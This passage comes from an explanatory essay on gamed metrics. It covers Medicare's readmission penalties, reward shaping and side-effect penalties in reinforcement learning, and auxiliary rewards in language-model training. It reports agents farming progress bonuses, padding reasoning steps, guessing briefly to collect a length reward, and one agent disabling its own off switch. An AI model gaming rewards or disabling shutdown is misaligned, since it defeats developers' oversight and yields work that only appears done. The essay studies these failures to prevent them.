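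In *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2016), Zuckerman and colleagues examined whether hospitals were replacing readmissions with observation stays. Between 2007 and 2015, readmission rates for the penalised conditions fell from 21.5 to 17.8 per cent, while observation stays within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6 to 4.7 per cent. Observation also rose for other conditions, from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent. If hospitals had been replacing readmissions with observation, those with the largest increases in observation should have had the largest falls in readmissions, but Zuckerman and colleagues found no significant relationship. MedPAC (2018) likewise concluded that the growth in observation stays offset only a small share of the fall in readmissions.

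*Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) counted every kind of return to hospital after about three million stays between January 2012 and September 2015. Total returns rose by 0.023 per 100 discharges each month. Over the whole period, that is roughly one more emergency visit, one more observation stay and one fewer readmission per 100 discharges. In *Revisits Have Increased Since Implementation of Program Intended to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), an announcement from the researchers' own medical centre, BIDMC, Wadhera argues that better care after discharge should have reduced total returns as well.

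The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Observation could have grown everywhere for a reason unrelated to readmission penalties, and total returns could then rise without any hospital deliberately substituting observation for readmission. The studies also cover different periods. Most of the fall in readmissions came between 2010 and 2012, so Wadhera and colleagues missed much of it, and their figures can't be used to determine whether total returns fell in those years.

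*Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* examines the point at which a swap would happen, comparing penalised conditions with others in three states with about a quarter of the country's Medicare patients. It finds that readmissions from the emergency department fell after the programme began. This suggests that some of the fall came from decisions about patients who had already returned, but it doesn't show whether those patients needed a hospital bed. Some probably did well at home, and sending them there may have been better care.

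### Counting days in hospital

CMS's measure of excess days in acute care includes these uncounted returns. It adds up the days a hospital's patients spend in emergency departments, under observation or back on a ward during the 30 days after discharge, and compares the total with the number expected for similar patients. An emergency visit counts as half a day.

Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 patients return and each stays for five days. The readmission rate is 20 per cent, and the returning patients spend 100 days in hospital. If the hospital keeps six of the 20 under observation for two days each instead of admitting them, its readmission rate falls by 30 per cent, to 14 per cent, while the number of days falls by 18 per cent, to 82. The total falls only because the observation stays are shorter than the readmissions they replace. If they also lasted five days, it would stay at 100.

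The measure also leaves out patients whom the hospital kept under observation the first time, however often they return, because it counts only returns that follow an inpatient stay.

Excess days also have no direct effect on the readmission penalty. The measure belongs to a separate programme in which hospitals lose part of their annual payment increase if they fail to report data, and CMS publishes the results. There seems to be no good evidence on whether publication has changed how hospitals use observation. Maryland might eventually provide some, because it runs its own scheme in place of the federal penalties. The state's regulator, HSCRC, uses excess days to monitor emergency and observation visits, and says it will consider adding these visits to the measure that determines payment.

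### Whether the penalties led to more deaths

A patient who dies at home a week after discharge can't be readmitted. A hospital that wrongly turned away returning patients could therefore lower its readmission rate even if some of them died.

In 2018, Gupta and colleagues reported on 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals in a quality registry. Between the years before the programme and the penalty period, adjusted readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0 to 18.4 per cent, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2 to 8.6 per cent. Later that year, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues examined 8.3 million Medicare stays over four 30-month periods in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. The death rate after discharge for heart failure had risen by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the programme. It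 rose by 0.49 points after Congress announced the programme and by another 0.52 once penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster than before, mostly among patients who had not been readmitted.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (2018), Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues used similar Medicare records and found no evidence of harm. They fitted a trend line to monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 and tested whether its slope changed when Congress created the programme or when penalties started. The trend in readmissions turned sharply downward in 2010, but the trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly for any of the three conditions.

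For heart failure, much of the disagreement may come from how the studies treated the years before 2010. Khera and colleagues found that deaths started to rise as early as 2007, by 0.007 points a month. Wadhera and colleagues' first period ended in September 2007, so for their baseline they compared a mostly flat period with a rising one. A steady rise of that size from October 2007, with no change in 2010, would produce an apparent acceleration of about 0.1 points, nearly half of the 0.22 that Wadhera and colleagues found after the announcement.

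However, Khera and colleagues' result doesn't rule out harm. Their best estimate is that the monthly rise in heart failure deaths increased by 0.006 points after the announcement, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. At the top of that range, deaths would average about 0.2 points higher over the next 30 months, close to what Wadhera and colleagues reported. The two studies do conflict on pneumonia, because Khera and colleagues found that the trend flattened after the announcement.

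Whether deaths appear to have risen also depends on when the counting starts. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of *admission*. This could happen if hospitals sent dying patients home or to hospice sooner, so that some died in the weeks after discharge instead of on the ward. MedPAC reports that the share of heart failure patients discharged to hospice rose by 1.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2017. Khera and colleagues found that deaths on the ward fell from 4.3 to 3.5 per cent of heart failure stays between 2006 and 2014. This shift can't fully explain the rise in deaths after discharge, however, because combined heart failure deaths on the ward and within 30 days of discharge still rose from 12.7 to 13.6 per cent.

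Risk adjustment complicates this dispute too. Recording more diagnoses per patient raises the expected number of deaths, which can make adjusted mortality appear to fall. MedPAC found lower adjusted mortality for every condition it studied and concluded that the programme had done no harm, but it acknowledged that coding explains part of the decline. Its raw figures are somewhat reassuring, since heart failure mortality rose slightly until 2015 and then returned to its 2011 level by 2017.

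The evidence is most reassuring for heart attack patients. Wadhera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge fell relative to the earlier trend in this group. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* finds that these deaths matched the projected rate among white patients and were lower than projected among Black patients. Harm to heart failure and pneumonia patients remains possible, but nobody has clearly established it.

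Medicare already pays hospitals partly according to mortality, through a separate scheme, the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program. It withholds 2 per cent of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to performance on several measures. This should in principle discourage hospitals from turning away patients who might die, but MedPAC says the existing schemes give hospitals a stronger incentive to reduce readmissions than deaths. The mortality measure also counts only deaths within 30 days of admission, so it excludes a patient who stays for five days and dies 28 days after going home.

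### The rules in 2026

Until recently, the programme counted only patients in traditional Medicare, where the government pays hospitals directly. More than half of beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the coverage. A hospital could therefore have concentrated its follow-up calls and clinic appointments on the minority whose readmissions counted. HealthLeaders reports that CMS's rule for fiscal 2026 adds Medicare Advantage patients to the readmission calculations. This removes the incentive to favour traditional Medicare patients and gives each hospital a larger sample. It may also create coding problems, since insurers and hospitals may record diagnoses differently.

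The next year's rule, issued on 31 July 2026, makes similar changes to the measures around the programme. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), the excess-days measures for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia will include Medicare Advantage patients from fiscal 2028 and cover two years of data instead of three. An excess-days measure for diabetes will follow in fiscal 2029. The mortality measures will change in the same way, but the new versions won't affect value-based payments until fiscal 2032.

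The rule also adds sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the readmission penalties. Hospitals will receive confidential estimates for two years before sepsis affects their payments in fiscal 2030. Adding sepsis closes a possible loophole, because when a patient has both pneumonia and sepsis, the hospital has some choice about which to list first. In Sukul and colleagues' data, discharges for blood infections rose by 80 per cent between 2008 and 2014 while those for pneumonia fell by 20 per cent. Better diagnosis or the higher price of a sepsis stay may explain the shift, so it doesn't prove that hospitals were avoiding penalties. But changing labels can distort these measures. MedPAC found that when new coding instructions moved about 50,000 cases out of the pneumonia category in 2017, recorded death rates rose for both pneumonia and COPD, although the combined rate fell slightly.

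In 2019 MedPAC proposed replacing Medicare's separate hospital schemes with one that used a single readmission measure and a single mortality measure for all conditions. Recording a different diagnosis would then no longer remove a patient from the count, though it could still affect risk adjustment. Readmissions, deaths and patients' experience would carry equal financial weight. Congress has not adopted the plan, and CMS is still adding conditions one at a time.

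Only the comparison of hospitals within income groups has clearly achieved its purpose, which was to make penalties fairer, not to improve care. Risk adjustment is probably better than comparing raw rates, but it made the programme look more successful than it was. The excess days measure could account for the neglected observation and emergency visits, but CMS would have to tie payments to it to find out how hospitals respond.

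## Progress bonuses and side-effect penalties in reinforcement learning

A researcher who trains an AI system can change one term in the reward, train again and compare the results, whereas CMS can't run the same hospitals twice under two sets of penalties. Reinforcement learning researchers studied added measures this way in two older lines of work. In one, they added bonuses for progress because rewards for finishing the task came too rarely for the agent to learn from them. In the other, they added penalties for side effects because the main reward didn't cover anything outside the task. In both cases, the agent hadn't gamed anything before researchers added the new term, which gave it an incentive to do so.

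### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An agent that starts by acting at random will almost never get that far, so a reward for arriving would teach it very little. They therefore also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. This earned it the bonus whenever its lap took it towards the goal, with no penalty when it turned back.

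An invented version with simple numbers shows why this pays. Reaching the goal earns 5 and ends the episode. Each step towards the goal earns 1, and a step back costs nothing. The discount factor *γ* is 0.95, which means that a reward counts for 5 per cent less with each step of delay. An agent one step from the goal earns 5 + 1 = 6 by finishing. If it steps back and then forward again for ever, it earns

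0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.7.

Two steps from the goal, the cycle starts with a rewarded step and is worth about 10.3, while riding to the goal is worth 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.7.

The designer could raise the reward for reaching the goal. If that reward is 10, finishing from one step away earns 11, which is more than the 9.7 earned by cycling. But the reward needed depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cycle is worth about 50, so a reward of 10 is too small.

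This kind of extra reward is called shaping, after a technique for training animals. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives another example, a soccer robot rewarded for getting the ball. The robot may learn to "vibrate" beside the ball, touching it again and again without trying to score.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that the agent cannot farm. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is then

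*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The agent gains by moving to a state with higher potential and has to pay the gain back if it leaves. Over three steps, with later bonuses discounted as usual, the total is

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + *γ*²[*γ*Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = *γ*³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀).

All the potentials in between cancel. If the episode ends at *s*₃ and the designer has set the potential there to zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, and the agent can't change where it started. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, leaving the same total. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the policy that was best before the bonus is still best.

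If the potential in the bicycle example is minus the number of steps to the goal, riding back from one step away earns 0.95 × (−2) + 1 = −0.9, and riding forward again earns 0.95 × (−1) + 2 = 1.05. Repeating these two moves forever is worth 1, while finishing is worth 5 + 1 = 6. Finishing is therefore worth 5 more than riding back and forth, the same difference as with no bonus.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two of the guarantee's conditions: the bonus must use the same discount factor as the agent, and the potential must be zero when the episode ends. If the designer instead gave a high potential to a dead end that stops the episode, the agent could enter it and keep the bonus.

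Recent papers seem to disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. Both can be right. The terms still cancel if the potential added when the agent enters a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves, but if the designer revises that value in between, part of the bonus stays in the total.

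Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary, in a limited sense. As Parr explains, any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in some environment, though it may be harmless in the designer's own. For example, the plain bonus of 1 per step did no harm when the reward for reaching the goal was 10. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that an agent can't accumulate a one-time milestone bonus, but that the bonus can still change which route the agent takes.

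The theorem doesn't help a designer whose original reward is wrong. Suppose the agent earns 5 for riding the bicycle to its destination and loses nothing for hitting pedestrians. If the best policy is to ride through a crowd, it will still be the best policy after the designer adds a potential-based bonus, and the agent may well find it sooner. To stop the gaming, the designer needs a term that can change the best policy, and the theorem doesn't cover such terms.

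The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Parr notes that a very poor potential can slow learning and waste the agent's exploration, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates and the size of the task's own rewards. The ideal potential is the reward the agent can expect from each state if it acts well. In the example, that is 5 from one step away and 4.75 from two. A step forward then earns 0.95 × 5 − 4.75 = 0, and a step back from the nearer state earns 0.95 × 4.75 − 5 = −0.49, so the agent can recognise a mistake immediately. In practice, designers have to estimate these values, because if they knew them they would already have solved the problem.

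### Penalties for side effects

A robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, then another for scratching the floor, and so on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for one general penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

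task reward − *β* × *d*(current state; baseline state),

where *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and *β* sets how much that matters. Some disruption is necessary, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A large enough task reward outweighs the penalty in that case.

The obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the state of the world when the agent started, but this also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to knock the sushi off the belt before it reaches the person.

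A natural fix is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. But this baseline fails on another grid, where a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent moves it, which earns a reward of 50. After the rescue, the vase is intact in the real world but broken in the imagined one, so the agent continues to be penalized. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step on which the two worlds differ. Ignoring discounting, an agent that keeps the vase safe for all 20 steps of the episode ends with about 30, while one that collects the reward, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break after four steps ends with about 46.

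Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems with a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing its work. Since an action such as putting a vase on a belt does its damage later, they also project the world forward with and without the action and compare the results.

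They had to choose the measure of distance *d* as well. Earlier methods asked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, and breaking a hundred costs no more. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0),

where *R*(*x*; *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) If pushing a box to one side cuts off one state in ten and pushing it into a corner cuts off six, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. The older measure gives 1 for both.

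The tests used a simple learning algorithm on each grid. For every penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of *β* from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. They scored the behaviour they wanted as 1 and the behaviour they wanted to avoid as 0, and the agent did not receive this score.

| Grid | No penalty | Relative reachability, starting state | Relative reachability, inaction | Relative reachability, stepwise |
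|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box near a corner | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

The table shows the discounted version. An undiscounted version that penalised only losses also did well on the vase grid with the inaction baseline, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so was not penalised.

On two of the grids, the wrong baseline was far worse than no penalty. A smaller penalty weight would not have helped. The agent loses no time or task reward by knocking the sushi off the belt, so even a tiny penalty makes that the higher-scoring choice. With no penalty, the agent was indifferent and usually left the sushi alone. Only a weight of exactly zero avoids harm here, much as with the contaminated customer rating in the factory example.

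The penalty was needed only in the box grid, where relative reachability worked with all three baselines. The older measure failed with all three because it gave the agent no reason to prefer the safer push.

The stepwise baseline has its own problem when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Because the baseline is a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A better default, such as following the road, would fix this, but the designer would have to define one for each task. The method also needed a perfect simulator and a comparison of every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny environments.

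Another test compared penalties that count only lost options with penalties that count any change. With the inaction baseline and discounting, agents with the first kind disabled their own off switch to reach the goal, while agents with the second kind left it alone. But penalising every change also discourages an agent from improving anything.

The underlying problem persists in much larger AI systems. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), including Krakovna, collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. They argue that systems trained on internet-scale data still exploit incomplete rewards and unstated constraints, sometimes more effectively than before. In one of their illustrations, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter hides things in the wrong cupboards. A general side-effect penalty might discourage that, but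 they do not test one.

### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Training language models to solve mathematics problems poses a difficulty similar to the one in the bicycle example. A model may write hundreds of words before reaching an answer. If training rewards only the answer, it discourages every step of a solution, even when only the last line is wrong. Developers have therefore tried adding a reward for each step, often from a process reward model, a reward model trained to score steps instead of whole answers.

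Adding up the scores for each step recreates the flaw in the bicycle's bonus. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models could earn very high totals by repeating unnecessary steps. In *PAPO* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters that trained only on step scores solved 2.4 per cent of the competition problems in OlympiadBench after 1,000 training steps. Its answers to hard problems were two to three times as long as before and drifted into filler such as sequences of digit sums. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to write steps that sounded like thinking, because they scored well, and eventually wrote nothing else.

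Averaging the step scores removes the simplest reason to repeat steps but creates a reason to split them. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward based 40 per cent on the average step score and 60 per cent on the verdict on the answer. Models broke simple operations into many small steps to raise the share of correct steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training on one set of step scores had the opposite effect, and the model ended up writing a single step and stopping.

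Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The model could pad it with six more steps that score 0.9, or stop after the first step.

| How the step scores count | Full solution | Padded solution | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.3 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Change from a starting score of 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

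*Stop Summation* proposes using the minimum step score, so a solution is worth no more than its weakest step. Padding then gains nothing, but stopping early can still raise the score unless the reward for a correct answer outweighs that gain. Only rewarding the change in score treats all three solutions alike, so the reward for the answer decides between them.

Other researchers kept the step scores and penalised the padding. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the reward for a calculus problem drops by 0.3 when a model repeats itself without reaching the right answer, and by 0.5 when it doesn't put its answer in the required format. A model can still gain by repeating itself if this adds more than 0.3 to its partial credit, or if the judge doesn't detect the repetition. The reward also can't fall below zero, so a solution that would have earned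 0.2 loses the same amount for one fault as for both.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a reward for sentences that were faithful to a source text similarly led to sentences that were true but added nothing. The paper added a penalty for resembling an earlier sentence. Penalising every resemblance would have punished long answers that returned to a subject for good reason, so the final version compares each sentence only with the most similar earlier one.

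It may be simpler to withdraw the bonus once it has served its purpose. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing system with a bonus for good intermediate steps, such as inspecting the footage. When the bonus had a fixed weight, the reward for intermediate steps kept rising after the 30th update while the reward for the finished edit fell, possibly because the system spent too many of its limited actions on inspection and reflection. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

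Systems that use software tools can learn to repeat one action to collect a bonus. *Learning to Present* (2026) gave an agent that makes slides a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. Most of the useful tools could fail and bring a negative reward, but a tool for reviewing the slides always reported success. By the 500th training step, the agent did little except review. Reviewing earned a small bonus without risking a negative reward, and the training did not penalise the agent for drifting away from its original behaviour.

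### Crediting only the change in score

*On Designing Effective RL Reward* had already tried a remedy similar to the one in Ng and colleagues' theorem. Its Delta method rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so a repeated step with the same score gets no reward. A second method, Clip, caps the scores so that most steps get zero reward and poor ones get a negative reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists both as defences against repetition and padding.

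The details of the comparison matter here as they did for side effects. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, examine an earlier bonus called MRT. They define the potential of a partial solution as the share of quick attempts to finish it that reach the right answer. As they write the formula, each segment of a solution earns a bonus proportional to

final result − potential at the start of the segment.

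A correct solution has a final result of 1, so a segment that starts from a potential of 0.7 earns 0.3, and one that starts from 0.1 earns 0.9. A model could therefore gain by getting into difficulty and then recovering, much as the vase agent gained by undoing its own rescue. Ai and colleagues also state that the potentials cancel over a whole solution, but this formula adds a separate bonus for every segment, so they do not cancel.

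Their replacement rewards the change in potential across a segment. A detour from 0.5 down to 0.1 and back up to 0.7 earns −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, the same as going straight from 0.5 to 0.7. They also discount long segments more heavily to encourage brevity, and accept that this gives up the theorem's guarantee. On Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the method averaged 77.5 per cent accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 74.2 for MRT and 74.4 for training on answers alone. Its answers were also 23 per cent shorter than with answers-only training. The test doesn't separate the effect of rewarding changes in potential from that of the length discount, and the token counts leave out the extra attempts that training needed.

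In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) did count the tokens used to calculate the extra rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several solutions to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. In one version, they rewarded only the answer. In another, they also cut each solution at five points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. If one of the four attempts succeeded from the cut before a segment and three succeeded from the cut after it, the segment's credit was 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

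After the same number of updates, the model with step credit was 1.5 percentage points ahead of the model trained on answers alone. But the extra attempts made up 91 per cent of all the text it generated. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces), it completed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for training on answers alone, and was 14.3 points behind. At equal training time the gap was smaller, at 7.8 points, because generating many short attempts at once takes less time than updating the model. Using one attempt per cut instead of four reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

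In a separate study with a faster learning rate, Singh and colleagues varied the weight on the step credit. With a low weight, accuracy stayed within 3 points of answers-only training. With a weight of 5, it ended 12.4 points lower. Answers stayed about as long as with the low weight, so the model wasn't padding, and the credit's updates still closely matched an independent estimate of how to raise accuracy. But the model's output became more random and moved much further from its starting point, which Singh and colleagues read as a sign of over-optimising the added reward. They had also centred and rescaled the credits within each solution, so the potentials no longer cancelled exactly and the theorem did not apply.

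These were small models, and a way to estimate progress with less compute could change the comparison. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. That is too strong for a term that meets the theorem's conditions, but such a term can still use more compute than its benefit justifies. Singh and colleagues got a better result without adding anything to the reward. They trained the model mainly on problems it was predicted to solve about half the time, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points for the same number of tokens. Doubling the initial learning rate came within half a point of that result.

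## A second reward in language model training

A developer who rewards a language model only for correct answers has little influence over the length or format of its answers, or the speed of the programs it writes. Long answers cost money and keep users waiting, and an automatic checker may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Developers therefore often add a second reward for brevity, format or speed. Unlike Ng and colleagues' progress bonus, this reward has to change which answer earns the most reward overall.

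Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a model can learn to collect the second reward and stop doing the task, even when that reward measures something the developer wants.

### How GRPO compares answers

GRPO, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. An answer's advantage is

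*A* = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. One is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the other three earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

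Only reward differences within the group affect training. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards correctness alone, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. It explains that when all the answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A second reward that every answer earns has no effect either. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that once an auxiliary reward becomes constant, the advantages are identical to those from correctness alone. A format reward may therefore do no harm once the model has learned the format, but a brevity reward continues to affect training as long as answers differ in length.

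### When the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues explain the takeover with a model of a single prompt, in which the AI system chooses among three actions. One earns nothing. The auxiliary action, such as guessing in a few words, always earns the auxiliary reward and is also correct with probability *η*. They call *η* the compatibility of the two rewards. The primary action, such as working through the problem, earns both rewards with the same probability *η*. When it doesn't earn both, it earns the primary reward alone with probability *ρ*, the primary success rate, and otherwise earns nothing.

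With *η* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.9, the chances are:

| Action | Both rewards | Correctness only | Brevity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess briefly | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Work it out | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 |

Suppose the developer averages the two rewards, so that an answer scores 1 for earning both and 0.5 for earning one. Guessing then scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average, while working out the answer scores 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. But if the developer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, guessing is worth 0.19 and working out the answer is worth 0.83, so the action with the higher training reward is worth less than a quarter as much to the developer.

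In general, guessing scores higher on average than an honest attempt by (1 − *η*)(1 − *ρ*) times the score for a single reward. This difference is positive whenever *η* and *ρ* are both below 1, because a guess always earns one reward and an honest attempt sometimes earns none. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then ends up choosing the auxiliary action every time, whatever policy it starts from. Their Theorem 1 covers any symmetric rule, meaning one whose total stays the same if the two rewards are swapped, provided that one reward scores more than none and both together score at least as much as one.

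The decline in true reward can come late in training. In one calculation, the policy starts by working out the answer 45 per cent of the time and guessing 5 per cent of the time. Working it out becomes more common at first because it displaces the action that earns nothing, so a developer who checked only the early results would see the true reward rising. Guessing later becomes dominant, reaching 99 per cent after 10,235 updates.

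The theorem describes where training ends but not how long it takes. When the two rewards are highly compatible, the takeover can require a million updates. The theorem also follows the average update, without the random variation of real training. The model keeps both probabilities fixed, although training normally makes a system better at solving problems. It also leaves out an action that is reliably both correct and brief, which is what the developer hopes the system will learn.

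Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If correctness is worth *w*ₚ to the developer and brevity *w*ₐ, working out the answer is better than guessing only when *ρw*ₚ is greater than *w*ₐ. A developer who valued the two equally should accept the guess. In the example, the equal weights are wrong, much like the weights on the factory's log and customer rating.

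### Short answers to maths problems

To test this on real models, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems for 500 steps and evaluated it on 1,498 new ones. The model received the auxiliary reward for any answer under 200 tokens. The main score, pass@4, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Reward in training | pass@4 | Average tokens | Share of answers both correct and short |
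|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| The lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Constraint on the share of short answers | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
| Each reward on its own scale | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Brevity only when the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

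With the average, the model stopped showing any reasoning and wrote only an answer of about nine tokens, although the reward was no higher for nine tokens than for 199. It was right on about 21 per cent of single attempts, and four attempts solved hardly any more problems than one, which suggests that it made nearly the same guess each time.

Before training, 4.9 per cent of the answers were correct and only 1.1 per cent were short. But a model can learn to write less on every problem at once, whereas learning to solve one problem may not help it solve the next.

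Averaging the reported rates equally gives the reward each trained model would earn. The guessing model would earn (1.000 + 0.207)/2 = 0.60, more than the model that learned short, correct answers (0.57) or the model trained only on correctness (0.35). The fault was in the developer's formula, since GRPO had found a policy that scored well on it.

The setting made correct answers hard to produce. Li and colleagues cut off responses at 512 tokens, and the untrained model averaged 497, so many of its solutions probably ended before the final answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, did better under the average. Its responses also shrank to nine tokens early in training, but it then recovered and swung back and forth. It ended with 58 per cent of single attempts correct, compared with 71 per cent from training on correctness alone.

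Chance can also affect the outcome. Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model from another family, Llama, once with the average and once with a rule that should produce identical updates when each reward is either 0 or 1. The model trained with the average kept writing short solutions and stayed between 55 and 62 per cent correct, but the other collapsed into bare answers. A single run can therefore be misleading about whether a particular combination of rewards is safe.

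### Why a smaller weight may not help

Lowering the weight on brevity, the obvious fix, made almost no difference in Li and colleagues' test, which gave brevity a weight of 0.1 and correctness 0.9. This time the problem was in the training rather than the formula. With those weights, the guessing model scores 0.28, while the model trained only on correctness would have scored 0.47.

The division by the standard deviation can explain this. Suppose a group contains one long correct answer, one short wrong answer and two long wrong answers. On a harder problem, nobody's answer is correct, but one of the four is still short. The advantages are:

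| Reward | Long correct answer | Short wrong answer | Short wrong answer on the harder problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Equal average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.72 | −0.40 | 1.73 |
| Brevity only when correct | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

The smaller weight works on the first problem by making the short wrong answer less likely. On the harder problem, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by their small standard deviation gives the short answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as if its reward were 1. The advantage would still be 1.73 if the weight were lowered to 0.001.

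Hard problems can therefore teach the model to guess, and it may then also guess on problems it could have solved. Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be in the three-action model with no compatibility between the rewards. At a primary success rate of 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the weight on correctness is safe. At 0.5, the limit is about half the weight on correctness for a policy that starts by mostly working things out, and 0.29 for one that starts by mostly guessing. At 0.2 or below, even a thousandth of the weight on correctness is too much.

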